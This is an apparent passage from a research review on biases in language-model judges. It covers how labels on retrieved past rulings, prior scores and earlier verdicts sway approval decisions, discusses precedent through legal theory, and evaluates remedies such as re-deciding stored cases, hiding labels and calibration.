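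Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may be using the past cases to infer what the new request lacks. That is a sensible way to read precedents, but it leads the model to refuse wrongly if the rules don't require the missing feature. Alternatively, strong cases may make an ordinary request look weak by comparison, whatever it lacks. Yao and colleagues cite a similar finding by Chen and colleagues (2024), whose models gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones.

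Both explanations predict a drop on requests that people would approve, so the human check can't distinguish them. A better test would use past cases that merit approval under an unrelated rule, which for the Steam request means a rule other than the limits on playtime and purchase date. These cases wouldn't show what the request lacks, so approval should fall only if strong cases raise the judge's standard.

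The past cases borrowed from other requests only approximate this test. For 52 of the 65 requests, every borrowed case that merited approval relied on a rule that the request's own near-copies also used. Only four requests had no overlap, which is too few to settle the question.

### Earlier judgments in the same conversation

A judge may also see past cases because it has just decided them. Temkit's AMEL study tested 12 models on code review, comment moderation and the healthiness of meals, using 84,088 calls. The models judged each item in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

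Temkit's abstract describes verdicts as following the history, but the paper's formula and raw data point the other way. The bias score is

bias score = P(target answer after the history) − P(target answer in a fresh conversation)

The target answer is "no" for the mostly-"no" and evenly split histories, and "yes" for the mostly-"yes" history. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means that "no" became less common.

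| Earlier judgments | Target answer | Average bias score | Change in "yes" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | no | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | no | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | yes | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

The raw data support this reading. On code review, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "Yes" a probability of 0.13 in a fresh conversation and a higher one after either kind of skewed history. Temkit also lists five comments, one of which calls an idea the dumbest ever. The same model rejected each comment all ten times in a fresh conversation, but accepted each all ten times after ten mostly negative judgments.

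The abstract reports an average shift of about five points towards "no". That figure is the plain average of the three scores in the table, and it mixes changes in "no" with changes in "yes". If we count every change in the same direction, the average shift is about nine points towards "yes".

So any run of judgments made the models more likely to answer "yes", but the increase was 6 points smaller after a mostly-"yes" run than after a mostly-"no" run. This looks like a weaker version of the facts contrast. The earlier judgments were all correct, so a run of "no" was also a run of bad code, offensive comments or unhealthy meals. Temkit was in effect changing the facts and verdicts together, and the facts seem to have had slightly more influence. The result therefore doesn't parallel the stronger effect of DENY labels in the refund experiment, although the abstract makes it look as if it does.

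In a similar test, Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek decide three clear-cut cases before each request. Its approval rate was 9.4 points lower after three approvable cases than after three deniable ones. The effect is again in the same direction, but the interval runs from −26.8 to 5.4, which includes zero.

Most of the AMEL shift seems to come from the earlier judgments rather than from the conversation's length. Temkit tested two small models on code review, replacing 50 evenly split judgments with trivia questions, such as what the capital of France is. The shift fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. On average, 5 judgments had about the same effect as 50.

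The finding that uncertain items shift most is only a rough guide to how far the verdicts moved, because it is based on the mixed average (0.36 standard deviations where a model had wavered in a fresh conversation, 0.15 where it hadn't). The finding that more capable models shift less has the same limitation. In addition, the differences among Anthropic's three models were within the margin of error, and Google's larger Gemini model shifted more than its smaller one, though the Gemini data were partial.

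### An earlier score for the same answer

If a team revises an output and grades it again, the judge's prompt may contain the previous score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether that score affects the new one. Eight judges scored 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision, numbered the attempt and gave a "prior score". Software drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text, but the prompt did not disclose this.

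All eight judges gave lower scores on average in this condition, and the 95% interval excluded zero for seven of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score dropped the most, by 0.706 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 22.3 percentage points. GPT-4.1 had the next largest drop, at 0.411 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 14.4 percentage points. Model size was a poor predictor of the drop, which was 0.254 points for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 0.009 for the one with 8 billion and 0.025 for the one with 70 billion.

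Every earlier score was a failing one, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would have raised the new one. The attempt number and the mention of a revision may also have contributed. Two closer tests of GPT-4.1 had conflicting results on whether the judge responds to the number itself. On a piece of creative writing, the earlier score's value hardly affected the first digit of the new score, as if only the fact of an earlier failure mattered. On a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27.

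Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 human-labelled samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when the prompt left out the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. On the other 219 samples, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers added a wrong label to the prompt.

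This drop of 7.8 points is far smaller than DeepSeek's label effect, even though a wrong verdict on the same item might seem likely to do more damage than one on a near-copy. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because this test compares a wrong label with no label rather than with the opposite label, and its samples weren't chosen for being borderline.

### One scored example

Some designers include a scored example to show the judge how to use the scale. Lail and Markham (2026) tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, using 1,753 questions with four candidate answers each. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 and got credit only if it scored the correct answer higher than the other three.

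The judge was right 71.7% of the time without a reference example. One good answer with its score raised this to 72.4%, and one bad answer raised it to 73.8%. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the gains are small at best. Averaging eight scores per candidate raised accuracy to 81.5%, and adding a reference example then made almost no difference (81.0% to 81.7%).

These results don't rule out that a strong reference makes the judge stricter. The judge scored all four candidates beside the same reference, so if a strong reference had lowered all four scores equally, the ranking would have stayed the same. When a judge approves or denies one request at a time, the same drop could change the verdict.

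### Length as an accidental rule

Past cases can also suggest a rule that nobody intended. If the approved replies in a store happen to be longer, a judge might treat length as a reason to approve. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested this kind of mistake on seven datasets in which each question has two possible answers. The tasks included judging sentiment and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

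The models received 16 examples, made up of the eight longest inputs with one answer and the eight shortest with the other. They did worse on test items whose length didn't match the examples for the correct answer. This bias generally appeared from about eight examples onwards and tended to grow with more. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between inputs for the two answers was enough to produce it. The bias showed no consistent pattern with size among four models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

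None of these models was acting as a judge, and the largest in the study had only 8 billion parameters. In most of their tests, Schoch and Ji also chose examples with the most extreme lengths, which would be rare in a real store of past cases. Three past rulings may be too few for a model to pick up a length rule, but a designer who retrieves a dozen should check for one. Unlike the facts contrast, this bias depends on the labels, since a model can't link length to approval unless the examples show which cases were approved.

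### Sorting the influences

The table groups these influences by direction. Their sizes are only roughly comparable because the studies used different tasks and some selected uncertain cases.

| What the prompt contains | Direction | Size | Tested on judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on near-copies of the request | Towards the label | About 31 to 54 points between DENY and APPROVE | Yes, three models |
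| Labels on near-copies of another request | Towards the label | About 9 points, possibly zero | Yes, DeepSeek only |
| Three approvals among four examples | Towards approval | 20 to 30 points above the human rate | Yes, one small model |
| A failing earlier score for the same answer | Towards a lower score | 0.01 to 0.71 points on a scale of 0 to 5 | Yes, eight models |
| Examples whose length differs by label | Towards the label that goes with the new item's length | Varies by dataset and model | No, only on classification tasks |
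| Facts that merit approval instead of denial | Away from approval | About 20 to 35 points | Yes, two models |
| Mostly "yes" earlier judgments instead of mostly "no" | Away from "yes" | About 6 points | Yes, 12 models |
| One scored reference example | Unknown | Accuracy up by 1 to 2 points, or not at all | Yes, mainly GPT-5.4 |

When past cases closely match the new request, their labels have the largest effect and usually outweigh their facts. When the past cases are only loosely related, their facts may matter more, at least for DeepSeek. Correcting every wrong label in a store would not remove the influence of those facts, because the cases may already have accurate facts and correct verdicts.

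## Is following past rulings a fault or the purpose?

In the invented example about the used car, two stored rulings denied replies much like the new one. If a judge denies the new reply because of those rulings, a designer who wants similar replies to get similar verdicts will be pleased, but one who treats the written principle as the authority will want the judge to disregard the rulings if the principle doesn't support the denial. The two designers could therefore disagree about whether the same label effect means the judge is working properly.

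### Right, wrong and open rulings

When a past ruling is right under the principle, both designers want the new verdict to match it. When the principle allows either answer, following the past ruling is consistent with the principle and stops similar replies from getting different verdicts by chance. The designers disagree when the past ruling is wrong. The first may accept some bad verdicts to keep the judge predictable, while the second sees one mistake being repeated across many verdicts.

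Following past rulings can still do some harm in open cases, where the principle allows either answer. The first verdict may be nearly arbitrary, and judges that follow it will turn it into a policy nobody chose.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give a way to tell these situations apart. They take two responses to the same prompt and ask, for each principle separately, which response fits it better. The answer is 1 for one response, −1 for the other and 0 for no preference. This gives three possible results:

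- **Consensus:** at least one principle has a preference, and no two principles have opposite ones.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle gives 1 and another gives −1.
- **Indifference:** every principle gives 0.

When the principles agree on which response is better, a recorded verdict is either right or wrong. When they conflict or favor neither response, someone has to use discretion, meaning their own judgment about which is better.

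Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o apply 21 principles to two public datasets of human preferences, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of the pairs of responses. Where the principles agreed, the human labellers chose the response the principles disfavoured in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the PKU data. By this standard, a store of past rulings built from Anthropic's dataset would be wrong in more than a quarter of the cases that the principles settle.

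The standard is open to question, because the labellers weren't working from those 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. When Buyl and colleagues asked GPT-4o which response was better overall, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus came from its own readings. On Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 did so 15.6% of the time. Some of the apparent human error is therefore probably disagreement with GPT-4o.

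A single principle can also leave the answer open. He and colleagues gave five open models 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitution and asked whether the responses in 1,000 real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. Some of the disagreement may arise because the rule has little to do with the conversation. It's hard to say, for example, whether help with a spreadsheet indicates such a desire. Even so, the rules leave many cases open that past rulings could help settle.

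### Past cases against written guidelines

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) compared deciding from past rulings with deciding from written rules on two tasks. The first was deciding whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The second was rating the toxicity of a social media post from 1 to 5 as one of two groups of people would. Both groups had seen toxic posts, but only one had been the target of any.

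Chen and Zhang ran two conditions with 95 human participants and with an OpenAI model, gpt-4-turbo-preview. In the guidelines condition, the decision-maker received the community's published rules or a list of signs of toxicity. In the past-case condition, the decision-maker received no guidelines, only the 15 most similar past cases with their decisions. The table shows the gain in accuracy from using past cases instead of guidelines.

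| Group | Gain for people, in points | Gain for the model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains are large, but the human samples were small. Each participant judged ten items, and the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang suggest that r/AmItheAsshole differed because its moderators were lenient even in ambiguous cases, such as stories they suspected were invented.

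The guidelines were also at a disadvantage in the toxicity task. Both groups of raters shared one list of signs, although people who have been targets tend to give higher toxicity ratings. The model couldn't infer from the list which group to imitate, but it could from the past ratings, which also showed how that group used the five-point scale.

### When agreement counts as accuracy

For the Reddit comments, the correct answer was whatever the moderators had done. For the toxicity ratings, it was the group's average, rounded to a whole number. The past cases came from the same records. If the moderators of r/Games often removed comments that their published rules allow, a model would score higher by copying the moderators than by following the rules.

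The experiment shows that past rulings help a model predict a group's next decision. This helps a designer who wants consistency, and it makes sense for toxicity ratings, where the aim is to match the group's own view. But the experiment doesn't test when a principle should override a ruling, because the scoring always counts the group's decision as correct. People who write principles for a feedback model might well want to reject some of its stored verdicts.

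### Binding and non-binding rulings

The way the model used the past cases also limits what we can infer. It saw the 15 cases one at a time, each in a prompt with the new item and the past case's recorded decision, and judged whether the past case was relevant. Software then took the most common decision among the relevant cases, breaking ties in favor of the most similar tied case. Past rulings used in this way are binding, because the final verdict has to come from them.

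The model could exclude a ruling but could not vote against it. If it found none of the 15 cases relevant, the software treated them all as tied and followed the most similar one, so a past ruling still decided the outcome.

The prompts also showed the model each past decision before it judged relevance. A model that leaned towards removing a comment could have marked the removals as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. The vote would then have reflected the model's own view, and the past cases would only have appeared to support it. Hiding the decisions during this step would test for that, but Chen and Zhang don't report such a test.

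With non-binding rulings, the decision-maker reads the past cases and then decides freely. Chen and Zhang tried this only with people. After sorting the cases, participants gave their own final decision, which did not have to match the vote. In four of the five groups, these decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from guidelines. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, they were 20.0 points more accurate, even though the binding vote had brought no significant gain there.

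Chen and Zhang conclude that it is important for precedents to be binding, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. With so few participants, the lack of a significant gain doesn't show there was none. They also compared the free decisions with the guidelines rather than directly with the binding vote. They didn't run the non-binding version with the model because they couldn't fit all the past cases into one prompt.

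A judge that receives three past rulings in its prompt is in much the same position as the participants who decided freely. The model's gains of 20.8 to 32.9 points came from a different procedure, so they don't measure how accurate such a judge would be. Past rulings can also have a large effect without being binding. In the refund experiments by Yao and colleagues, the labels on past cases shifted approval rates by tens of points, even though the cases had no formal authority.

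The comparison also doesn't test guidelines and past cases together. A feedback model with a ruling store would have both, and the hardest question is what it should do when they conflict.

### What the legal comparison supports

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the problem of guiding AI models with theories of how judges should decide cases. It reports no experiments, but it explains well why following past rulings might be the purpose. Under a system of precedent, judges sometimes have to follow decisions they disagree with. If they followed only the ones they agreed with, precedent would never change a verdict. By the same reasoning, if the labels in a store of past rulings had no effect on a model judge, the store would do little to make that judge more consistent.

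Legal systems differ in how much weight they give a single ruling. Caputo mentions *jurisprudence constante*, a doctrine from civil-law systems (those built mainly on written codes) that gives precedent force only after a long series of similar decisions. A designer could copy this by giving little weight to a lone ruling. Three matching labels from one search would be a poor substitute for such a series, especially if the same judge produced all three.

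Legal theorists also disagree about whether principles or cases should come first. Ronald Dworkin argues that a judge should discard principles that don't fit most of the important past cases, then choose whichever remaining one puts the law in the best moral light. This method lets a judge reject an isolated bad ruling. Cass Sunstein starts from particular cases and builds modest principles out of them, partly because people can often agree on an outcome without agreeing on its deeper justification. Caputo favours combining written principles with varied human decisions that show how to apply them. This is close to giving a feedback model a store of past rulings, and he says the idea needs empirical testing.

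He and colleagues are mainly concerned with consistency. They point out that courts have other safeguards besides precedent, such as review by higher courts, and that methods for training AI on written principles lack comparable ones. Their experiments on rewording rules also show why consistency alone is not enough. They had one model read each rule in 12 different ways and measured the disagreement as entropy:

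D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of readings that lead to verdict y. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly.

One rule said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and other cruelty. Its average disagreement over 5,000 conversations was 0.265. Disagreement fell to 0.027 after the rule was rewritten to say only that a response must not promote or condone these things. (One passage in the paper swaps the two wordings.) Most of the seven people who checked the rewrite saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule clearly requires less. For example, readers could argue about whether a recipe opposes torture, but it doesn't promote torture. He et al. acknowledge that more consistent judgments may still depart from what the rule's author intended. The same is true of judgments that consistently follow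 a bad ruling.

Buyl and colleagues think annotators and models exercise discretion with too little oversight. In their view, annotators can now set "precedents" as they please. Courts build precedent one case at a time, which leaves room for review and correction, but a model can repeat a choice across millions of conversations at once.

They also measured how often models and human labellers rank two competing principles in opposite order. Two random rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o differed from the human labellers on 35.1% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 36.6% and DeepSeek-V3 on 52.8%. A reward model (a model that scores responses) trained on the human choices differed on only 14.3%. So a model can learn from past choices how to weigh principles against each other, which the principles themselves don't specify. However, the reward model learned from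 a large training set, and a model may learn much less from a few rulings in a prompt.

### Distinguishing and overruling

Courts can decline to follow an earlier ruling in two ways. A judge can distinguish the ruling, leaving it in force but finding that it does not apply to the new case because the facts differ in a relevant way. A court with the authority can also overrule it, which means declaring it wrong, and later courts then stop following it. The US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision on abortion, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). As Caputo notes, the majority wrote that following precedent is "not an inexorable command", while the dissenting judges accused it of abandoning *stare decisis*.

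In Chen and Zhang's procedure, marking a past case as irrelevant corresponds to distinguishing it. Nothing in the procedure corresponds to overruling.

The Steam refund request is a good test of whether a model disregards past rulings when the cases differ, because each of the three past cases differs from the request in an obvious way, such as a ban for cheating. A judge that disregarded all three rulings would reach the same verdict whether their labels were APPROVE or DENY. DeepSeek's verdict matched the labels in every try.

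The judge might instead have been following the rulings for a good reason. If a shop really did refund a customer after 120 hours of play, a customer with the same complaint and only three hours has a stronger claim. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument. Likewise, refusing a strong request is a reason to refuse a weaker one. But a correct label gives no such argument, because refusing a refund to a cheat is very little evidence of what an honest customer deserves.

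A judge that reasoned this way should therefore respond much more to false labels than to correct ones, assuming that near-copies that merit approval are stronger than the new request and those that merit denial are weaker. As a rough check on the public policies, we can add the rise in approval from APPROVE labels to the fall from DENY labels, both measured against unlabelled cases. The total is 41.9 points for false labels and 41.5 for correct ones.

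The total shifts for false and correct labels are almost equal in percentage points, but converting the average rates to log-odds gives totals of about 2.8 for false labels and 1.7 for correct ones. DeepSeek may therefore have been somewhat sensitive to the argument. Still, a drop of 30.5 points from correct denials is hard to defend as reasoning from precedent.

DeepSeek did respond much less to labels on near-copies of a different request, which looks a little like distinguishing. But the cases most similar to a new request may still differ from it in the fact that decides the outcome. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, as Sunstein acknowledges, so a judge needs some idea of which similarities matter. H.L.A. Hart, another legal theorist whom Caputo discusses, gives the example of a father who shows his son how to behave in church by taking off his hat before going in. The son can't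 tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy.

A bare label has the same problem, because it records an outcome without the reason for it. A written opinion can name the fact that mattered, and a carefully chosen set of cases can reveal it. Caputo describes a project that varies one feature of a case, such as the user's age, and asks people to judge each version. If their decision changes when the user is changed from a child to an adult, the set shows that age matters, which three near-copies with the same label can't show.

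There is less evidence about anything like overruling. DeepSeek's inconclusive results on the arithmetic requests suggest that a clear rule may outweigh wrong rulings. But a judge that ignores a wrong ruling hasn't overruled it, because the ruling stays in the store, where later searches may find it until someone corrects or removes it.

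## How can wrong rulings in the store be kept from spreading?

The best-tested remedy is to have a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, then show the judge that verdict instead of the stored one. Yao and colleagues found that this removed most of the effect of wrong labels, but the model rechecking the cases made mistakes of its own. Calibrating the judge or balancing its examples corrects a general lean towards one verdict, but does little about a single wrong ruling that closely matches the new case.

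### Deciding the stored cases again

A designer can't just correct the wrong rulings, because nothing marks them as wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore tested a check that ignores the stored label. They built a store of 468 past cases under their six fictional policies. DeepSeek had confirmed 288 of the labels by deciding each case the same way twice, and code computed the other 180 from a single rule. For each of 34 borderline requests, a keyword search retrieved the three best matches, and 96 of the 102 retrieved cases were near-copies of the request.

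They then flipped some of the labels, either at random, which resembles scattered clerical errors, or starting with the cases that the search ranked highest, which the judge is most likely to see. Before DeepSeek decided a request, a checker (DeepSeek itself or Claude Haiku 5.5) decided the three past cases using the policy and each case's facts, and its verdicts replaced the stored labels. In the full version, the checker decided each case in a separate call. In a lighter version, it decided all three in one call, and only cases with low confidence or an unusually close match got a separate call.

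The deviation in the table is how many percentage points DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the flipped labels, compared with its decisions when the labels were correct. The last column gives its accuracy on 44 easier requests, whose answers the rules determine, when 25% of labels were flipped at random.

| What the judge saw | Deviation, 25% random flips | Deviation, 25% targeted flips | Accuracy on easier requests |
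|---|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | 18.3 | 40.2 | 94.7% |
| Stored labels and an instruction to re-derive each decision | 10.8 | 39.2 | 97.0% |
| Re-decided labels (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 | 94.7 to 97.0% |
| Facts without labels | 2.9 | 16.7 | 96.2% |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 | 89.4% |

Re-deciding the labels brought the deviation close to zero under random flips and below 10 points under targeted flips. The 95% interval for the reduction excluded zero for three of the four versions under random flips and for all four under targeted flips. Telling the judge to re-derive the past decisions itself was much less effective and made almost no difference under targeted flips. The stored label was still in the prompt and evidently still influenced the judge.

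Flipping 10% of the labels in the targeted way produced a larger deviation (53.3 points) than flipping 25%. With 25% flipped, wrong approvals and wrong denials were more often retrieved for the same request and cancelled out, so the share of decisions with a net error in one direction fell from 91.2% to 61.8%. Dividing each deviation by its share gives about 58 points per affected decision with 10% flipped and 65 points with 25% flipped, so more flips still caused a larger deviation where the errors didn't cancel.

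### Why the check missed its planned goal

Before the experiment, Yao and colleagues set a goal for a different score, the shown-label shift. They wanted re-deciding to cut it by at least 70% when 25% of labels were flipped at random. The four versions cut it by an estimated 31 to 50%, and the interval for each cut included zero.

Both scores measure how much the verdict changes from the one the judge gives when the labels are correct, but they define the positive direction differently. For the deviation, positive is the direction of the flips in the store, whatever labels the judge saw. For the shown-label shift, positive is the direction of the errors in the labels the judge saw, including any errors the checker made.

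Suppose the search retrieves three cases whose correct labels are DENY, DENY and APPROVE, but the store wrongly records the first as APPROVE. The three rows below are separate requests that retrieve these same cases.

| Labels the judge saw | Change in its verdict | Shown-label shift | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored: APPROVE, DENY, APPROVE | DENY to APPROVE | +1 | +1 |
| Re-decided, all correct: DENY, DENY, APPROVE | DENY to APPROVE | 0 | +1 |
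| Re-decided, last one wrong: DENY, DENY, DENY | APPROVE to DENY | +1 | −1 |

In the second row, the judge saw no wrong labels, so the change must be due to chance, and the shown-label shift excludes it. In the third row, the checker corrected the stored mistake but made a new one, which the verdict followed. The shown-label shift counts this as a harmful change, while the deviation counts it as a move away from the flipped label.

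The percentage by which a checker reduces the shown-label shift depends as much on how bad the store is as on how good the checker is. The checker never reads the stored labels, so the shift with its labels is the same for a clean store as for a bad one. That shift was between 7.8 and 10.8 points, all due to the checker's own errors, compared with 15.7 points with the stored labels. A 70% cut would have required a shift below about 4.7 points. With targeted flips, the stored labels produced a shift of 42.2 points, so the same checkers would have cut it by 74 to 82% without being any more accurate.

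The deviation has the opposite weakness, because the checker's mistakes can cancel out if they point in different directions. A deviation near zero therefore doesn't prove that the verdicts were right. On a clean store, re-deciding changed 21.6 to 30.4% of decisions and repeating the same prompt changed 14.7%, but the difference was clear for only one of the four versions. Yao and colleagues also added the deviation after making their original plan, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

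As a rough guide, re-deciding stored labels may not be worth it when fewer than one in ten is wrong. With 10% of labels flipped at random, the stored labels produced a deviation of 8.5 points, about the same as the shift from the checkers' own errors. The break-even point could easily be higher in practice, because DeepSeek had itself confirmed most of the correct labels in this store and was therefore unusually likely to agree with them.

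Re-deciding can also discard deliberate rulings when the principle leaves the answer open. In the invented used-car example, suppose a panel of people had deliberately ruled that a late admission of uncertainty isn't enough. A checker given only the principle might decide that it is enough, and the panel's ruling would never reach the judge. A designer could instead have a person review any case where the checker and the store disagree. Unlike replacing labels at retrieval, this would preserve deliberate rulings and correct the store itself, but Yao and colleagues didn't test it.

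### Hiding the verdicts

Removing the labels takes less work than re-deciding because it needs no checker. It did about as well as re-deciding under random flips, with a deviation of 2.9 points, but worse under targeted flips, where the deviation was 16.7 points.

A judge that sees no labels can't follow wrong ones, so wrong labels can't explain the 16.7-point deviation. That deviation is measured against decisions made with *correct* labels in view, which also influence the judge. If three past cases are correctly labeled DENY, the judge will tend to deny the new request. Without those labels it will approve more often, as it would if someone had flipped them to APPROVE. Showing no past cases at all gave a similar deviation of 18.6 points. The 16.7 points therefore mostly reflect the loss of correct guidance.

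If the ruling is hidden, the judge can't use the store to clarify a vague principle. In the used-car example, the judge would still see that earlier replies had admitted uncertainty in their last lines, but not whether this had been ruled acceptable.

Hiding the verdicts in past cases also leaves nothing to counter the influence of their facts. DeepSeek was more lenient when shown unlabelled cases that merited denial than when shown ones that merited approval, so a designer who hides the verdicts to make past cases neutral may only replace one influence with another.

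Still, unlabelled cases seem to have helped with the easier requests. DeepSeek decided 118 of 132 correctly without past cases, and 127 when it saw the facts of past cases without their labels. It got 125 right when the stored labels were included, even though a quarter of them were wrong, so most of the benefit on these requests probably came from the facts.

Correct labels don't guarantee useful examples either. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of demonstrations while keeping each one a correct example of the task. Accuracy could still fall substantially on sentiment classification, logical reasoning and maths problems, especially for smaller models and harder tasks. Even after repairing every label, a designer still needs to test whether the retrieved cases improve the verdicts.

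### Dividing out a general lean

Calibration works on the judge's output instead of the store. Zhao and colleagues developed a version for GPT-3, which they call contextual calibration, to correct biases such as the one towards the most common label in the prompt. For a judge, it would work like this:

1. Keep the instructions and past rulings as they are, but replace the new case with an empty input such as "N/A".
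2. Record the probability that the judge gives each verdict. An empty input contains nothing to judge, so any preference is a lean caused by the rest of the prompt or by the judge's training.
3. Put the real case back and record the probabilities again.
4. Divide each verdict's probability by its probability on the empty input, then rescale the results to add up to one.

In symbols, with C for the rest of the prompt,

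corrected P(y) ∝ P(y | case, C) / P(y | "N/A", C)

Suppose the judge gives Yes a probability of 0.70 on the empty input and 0.65 on the real case. The calculation is

Yes: 0.65 / 0.70 = 0.93
No: 0.35 / 0.30 = 1.17
corrected P(Yes) = 0.93 / (0.93 + 1.17) ≈ 0.44

The verdict changes from Yes to No. With two possible answers, the correction amounts to raising the threshold for Yes from 0.50 to 0.70, and this case falls below it.

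When Zhao and colleagues showed GPT-3 one positive and one negative film review, it gave the empty input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Calibrating the model to correct this bias improved accuracy on most of their tasks, sometimes by a lot. When the largest GPT-3 model sorted news by topic with four examples, its average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. The choice of empty input also affects the result. On film reviews with one example, accuracy was 66.5% before calibration, 69.1% after calibration with the word "the" and 74.2% with "N/A". Averaging three empty inputs raised it to 79.0%.

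### Better estimates of the lean

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that a subject's vocabulary can bias a model toward one label even when the input has no meaning. GPT-J had no preference between "neutral" and "hate" when it received random English words. When the random words came from a set of tweets used to test hate-speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two classes were nearly balanced in that set.

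Their version of calibration averages the model's lean over 20 strings of random words taken from the task's own texts. On three sets of tweets with this problem, GPT-3's average F1 score with eight examples was 47.4 before calibration, 49.8 with Zhao and colleagues' method and 61.8 with the new one. When the prompt included task instructions, the older method lowered the score of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model, from 64.1 to 56.7.

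Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, calibrate a model by averaging its probabilities over a batch of real inputs instead of using artificial ones. This worked well with only about 10 unlabeled inputs. They also found that artificial inputs can introduce a bias. One task asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and when both fields contain "N/A", the match makes the model lean towards yes. Calibrating with "N/A" lowered accuracy on this task from 81.2% to 56.9% for one of Google's PaLM 2 models, while batch calibration raised it to 82.5%. A judge that compares an answer with a reference could easily have the same problem.

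Batch calibration has two problems of its own when used with a ruling store. First, it treats any lean in the average verdict as bias. If nine out of ten requests really do merit denial, the correction would push good verdicts towards approval. Second, the lean depends on the examples in the prompt, which retrieval changes for every request. The designer would have to run a new batch with each set of retrieved rulings, which takes about 10 extra calls per request, compared with one when calibrating on an empty input.

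Both kinds of calibration need the judge's probabilities. If a service returns only the verdict, the designer could estimate them by asking the judge the same question many times, which again adds cost.

### Calibration for judges

Recent calibration methods for judges mostly correct other biases. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) addresses judges that prefer the first of two answers or the option marked A. The method swaps the positions and the letters, then learns an adjustment that makes the judge's preferences agree across the swaps. This works because the swaps don't change which answer is better, whereas swapping the labels on past rulings would make correct rulings wrong.

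*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a more general method that adjusts a judge's probabilities to reduce bias in many groups of cases at once, such as answers written by models from the judge's own family. The method also made the judge more accurate on benchmarks where it had to choose between two answers. A designer might try defining a group as all cases where most of the retrieved rulings are approvals, but the benchmarks did not test the effect of retrieved rulings.

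Ahmad and colleagues recommend calibration for their video judge, whose acceptance rate jumped when three of its four examples were approvals. They expect it to work because the bias affects the same Yes and No probabilities that calibration corrects, but they left testing it, the experiment that would matter most here, for later.

### Why one close match escapes

Even a perfect estimate of the judge's general lean, measured with an empty input, would miss most of the effect that a wrong ruling has on a near-copy of the ruled case. That effect depends on how similar the new case is to the ruled one, and an empty input isn't similar to either.

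Suppose a judge would give a request a 0.40 probability of approval on its own, but a wrong APPROVE ruling on a near-copy raises this to 0.80. When "N/A" replaces the request, it bears little resemblance to the near-copy, and the judge gives approval a probability of 0.55. Dividing out this bias toward approval lowers 0.80 only to about 0.77, so the judge still wrongly approves the request.

In the refund experiments, labels had only about a fifth of their usual effect when the past cases were near-copies of a request other than the one being judged. Calibrating with an empty input would presumably measure something closer to that weaker effect, so it could miss much of the labels' influence. A designer could try to measure the full influence by using inputs closer to the past cases, but correct rulings on near-copies also have a strong influence. Dividing out all of that influence would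 remove the effect of the right rulings along with the wrong ones, much like hiding the labels.

### Balancing the examples

Showing the judge equal numbers of approvals and denials removes the simplest cause of majority-label bias. Ahmad and colleagues point out that designers often choose examples because they are good, or take them from a strong system's output, so approvals will usually outnumber denials unless someone checks.

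Balancing the examples makes the overall acceptance rate more realistic, but it doesn't make individual verdicts reliable. With balancing, the video judge's acceptance rate was close to the human rate only because its false accepts and false rejects nearly cancelled out.

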